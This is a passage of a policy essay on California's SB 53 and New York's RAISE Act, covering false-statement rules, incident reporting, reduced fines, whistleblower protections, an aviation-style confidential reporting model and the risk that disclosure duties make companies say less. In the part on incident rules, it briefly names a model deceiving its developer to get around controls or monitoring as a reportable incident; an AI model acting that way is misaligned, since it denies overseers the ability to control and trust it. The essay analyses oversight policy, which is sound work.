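Both laws forbid a developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its most advanced models. They also forbid large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement has to meet both conditions, so a sincere claim could still break the law if no reasonable company would have made it without further testing.

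These rules punish false reports more directly than bad news, since neither law limits how much risk a developer may report. But a developer can also be fined for not following its framework, so it still has a reason to conclude that a model is below the framework's danger thresholds.

The incident rules are narrower than their name suggests, because a critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count. The Medicare breach in Australia would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident.

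Even if the deadlines had applied, they would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the breach to tell the Australian government, while California would have allowed 15 days and New York 72 hours. Neither deadline would have covered the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a developer that monitors its agents less closely detects fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. New York's law does make it harder to postpone a report by investigating until every fact is certain, because the 72 hours can start once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

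Legislators reduced the fines before either law took effect. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to an official State Assembly analysis. New York's maximums fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If a false statement helped it avoid a $50 million delay, the fine alone would not deter it, even if detection were certain. A state could count each statement as a separate violation, though, and bad publicity or a shareholder lawsuit might cost more than the fine.

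In both states only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking these rules. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any case under SB 53, even though the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the kind of commitment the law covers. New York's act is not yet in force.

### Staff who contradict the company

An attorney general can't see a developer's internal test results, so a case may depend on an employee who can. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from talking. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After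 the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI released former employees from them.

OpenAI promises in its current policy to protect staff who raise concerns. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 scaling policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. But a company can rewrite its own policy, so SB 53 makes some of these protections law.

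SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" for reporting a concern. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. If they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

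Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. In the earlier example of a logging fault, these rules would let the researcher report the problem without going through her team leader or the chief executive.

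Many people fall outside this protection. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, and an engineer who works on products may not count as responsible for safety. Someone who notices that the marketing team has inflated a coding score probably isn't reporting a catastrophic risk. The section also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53 to the authorities, and New York's general labour law protects employees and contractors there. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people across the country who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

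Evidence from other industries suggests that insiders are valuable in exposing fraud and often suffer for speaking up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they were fired, quit under duress or lost important responsibilities. This figure probably overstates the risk to an average person who speaks up, because it relies on the employees' own accounts and the study leaves out problems that companies fixed quietly after an internal warning.

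The same study found that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can receive a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The SEC also pays whistleblowers, usually 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases. WilmerHale reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in the 2026 fiscal year, an average of about $2.4 million each.

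SB 53 offers no reward to employees who report violations. Even if it paid them 30% of the largest fine for one violation, an employee would receive $300,000, which may be far less than the shares or future salary they would put at risk. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so an agency has to check each report before acting. Soviet informants such as Evtiukhin, who exposed false meat deliveries, had neither a reward nor reliable protection.

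### Confidential reports in aviation

Sometimes the person with the best information about a danger is the one who made the mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

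The FAA responded by inviting pilots and air traffic controllers to report their mistakes. Many didn't trust an agency that could also take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and the FAA can't use the report as evidence against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person:

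- broke the rule inadvertently;
- sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it;
- has not been found in violation during the previous five years.

The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, even if the pilot files a report. The FAA can also still punish anyone who breaks a rule on purpose.

These reports can show that a danger exists and how it arises, for example when two pilots misread the same chart. But they can't show how common the danger is, because a rise in reports may only mean that pilots have become more willing to send them. Ranking airports by number of reports would also give pilots and airlines a reason to stop sending them.

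An AI version could let a tester report that they had accidentally given an agent a working password, even if the agent did no damage. It should not protect a manager who hides a break-in from the victim. California and New York already keep incident reports out of public records and will publish anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. But neither law promises leniency for promptly reported mistakes, and both require developers to report only the most serious incidents, not near misses.

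Anonymity would also be harder to preserve than in aviation. A report of a misread chart could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so a detailed account of a new kind of failure could identify the company and perhaps the team. The body collecting the reports might have to send some warnings to other developers in confidence and publish only general lessons.

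### Do disclosure duties teach companies to say less?

Laws against misleading statements may also discourage honest ones. A developer's lawyer might reason that declining an interview avoids the risk of being sued over it. Suppose a precise statement, such as "attackers succeeded in 8% of attempts", carries a 5% chance of $10 million in legal costs and penalties, for an expected cost of $500,000. The company then has a reason to prefer "our safeguards are robust", which is much harder to disprove but gives the reader much less information.

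*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data. A full summary could help a copyright owner sue the developer. The penalty for not providing a summary is at most $2,500 per violation, if the state enforces the law through its general rules on unfair competition. A developer may therefore decide to break the law, or to comply using only a vague phrase such as "publicly available online content".

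Companies can also respond by warning about everything. When US law required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company was less likely to pay a penalty for reporting too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly say that every model might pose a catastrophic risk. This would be legally safe but wouldn't help customers or regulators tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

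Requiring developers to make some claims weakens the objection, because they can no longer avoid penalties on those subjects by staying silent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Failing to publish this carries the same maximum fine as a false statement. A developer that removes something for security or commercial reasons must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

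The word "summaries" still allows vague disclosures. Neither law requires a developer to say how many attacks its testers tried or how many succeeded. Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format, which would make omissions easier to see. A form for safeguards could require the model version, the number of attempted and successful attacks, and the test's known weaknesses. The penalty for leaving a box blank could be set higher than what a developer would expect to lose by filling it in honestly. The good-faith exemption would protect a developer whose careful answer turned out to be wrong.

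A form can't replace everything that companies and their staff say voluntarily, and the chilling effect is probably strongest on those voluntary statements. The evidence for this effect is mixed so far. In SB 53's first year, OpenAI and Anthropic continued to publish long documents with unfavourable results. But Anthropic also wrote a thinner framework to satisfy the law, as a cautious lawyer would recommend, and Gallagher criticised that framework.

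Disclosure laws also need someone to check what companies disclose. Shen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples of food in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Without surprise checks, a law that required AI developers to publish a failure rate could replace vague claims with precise but false ones.
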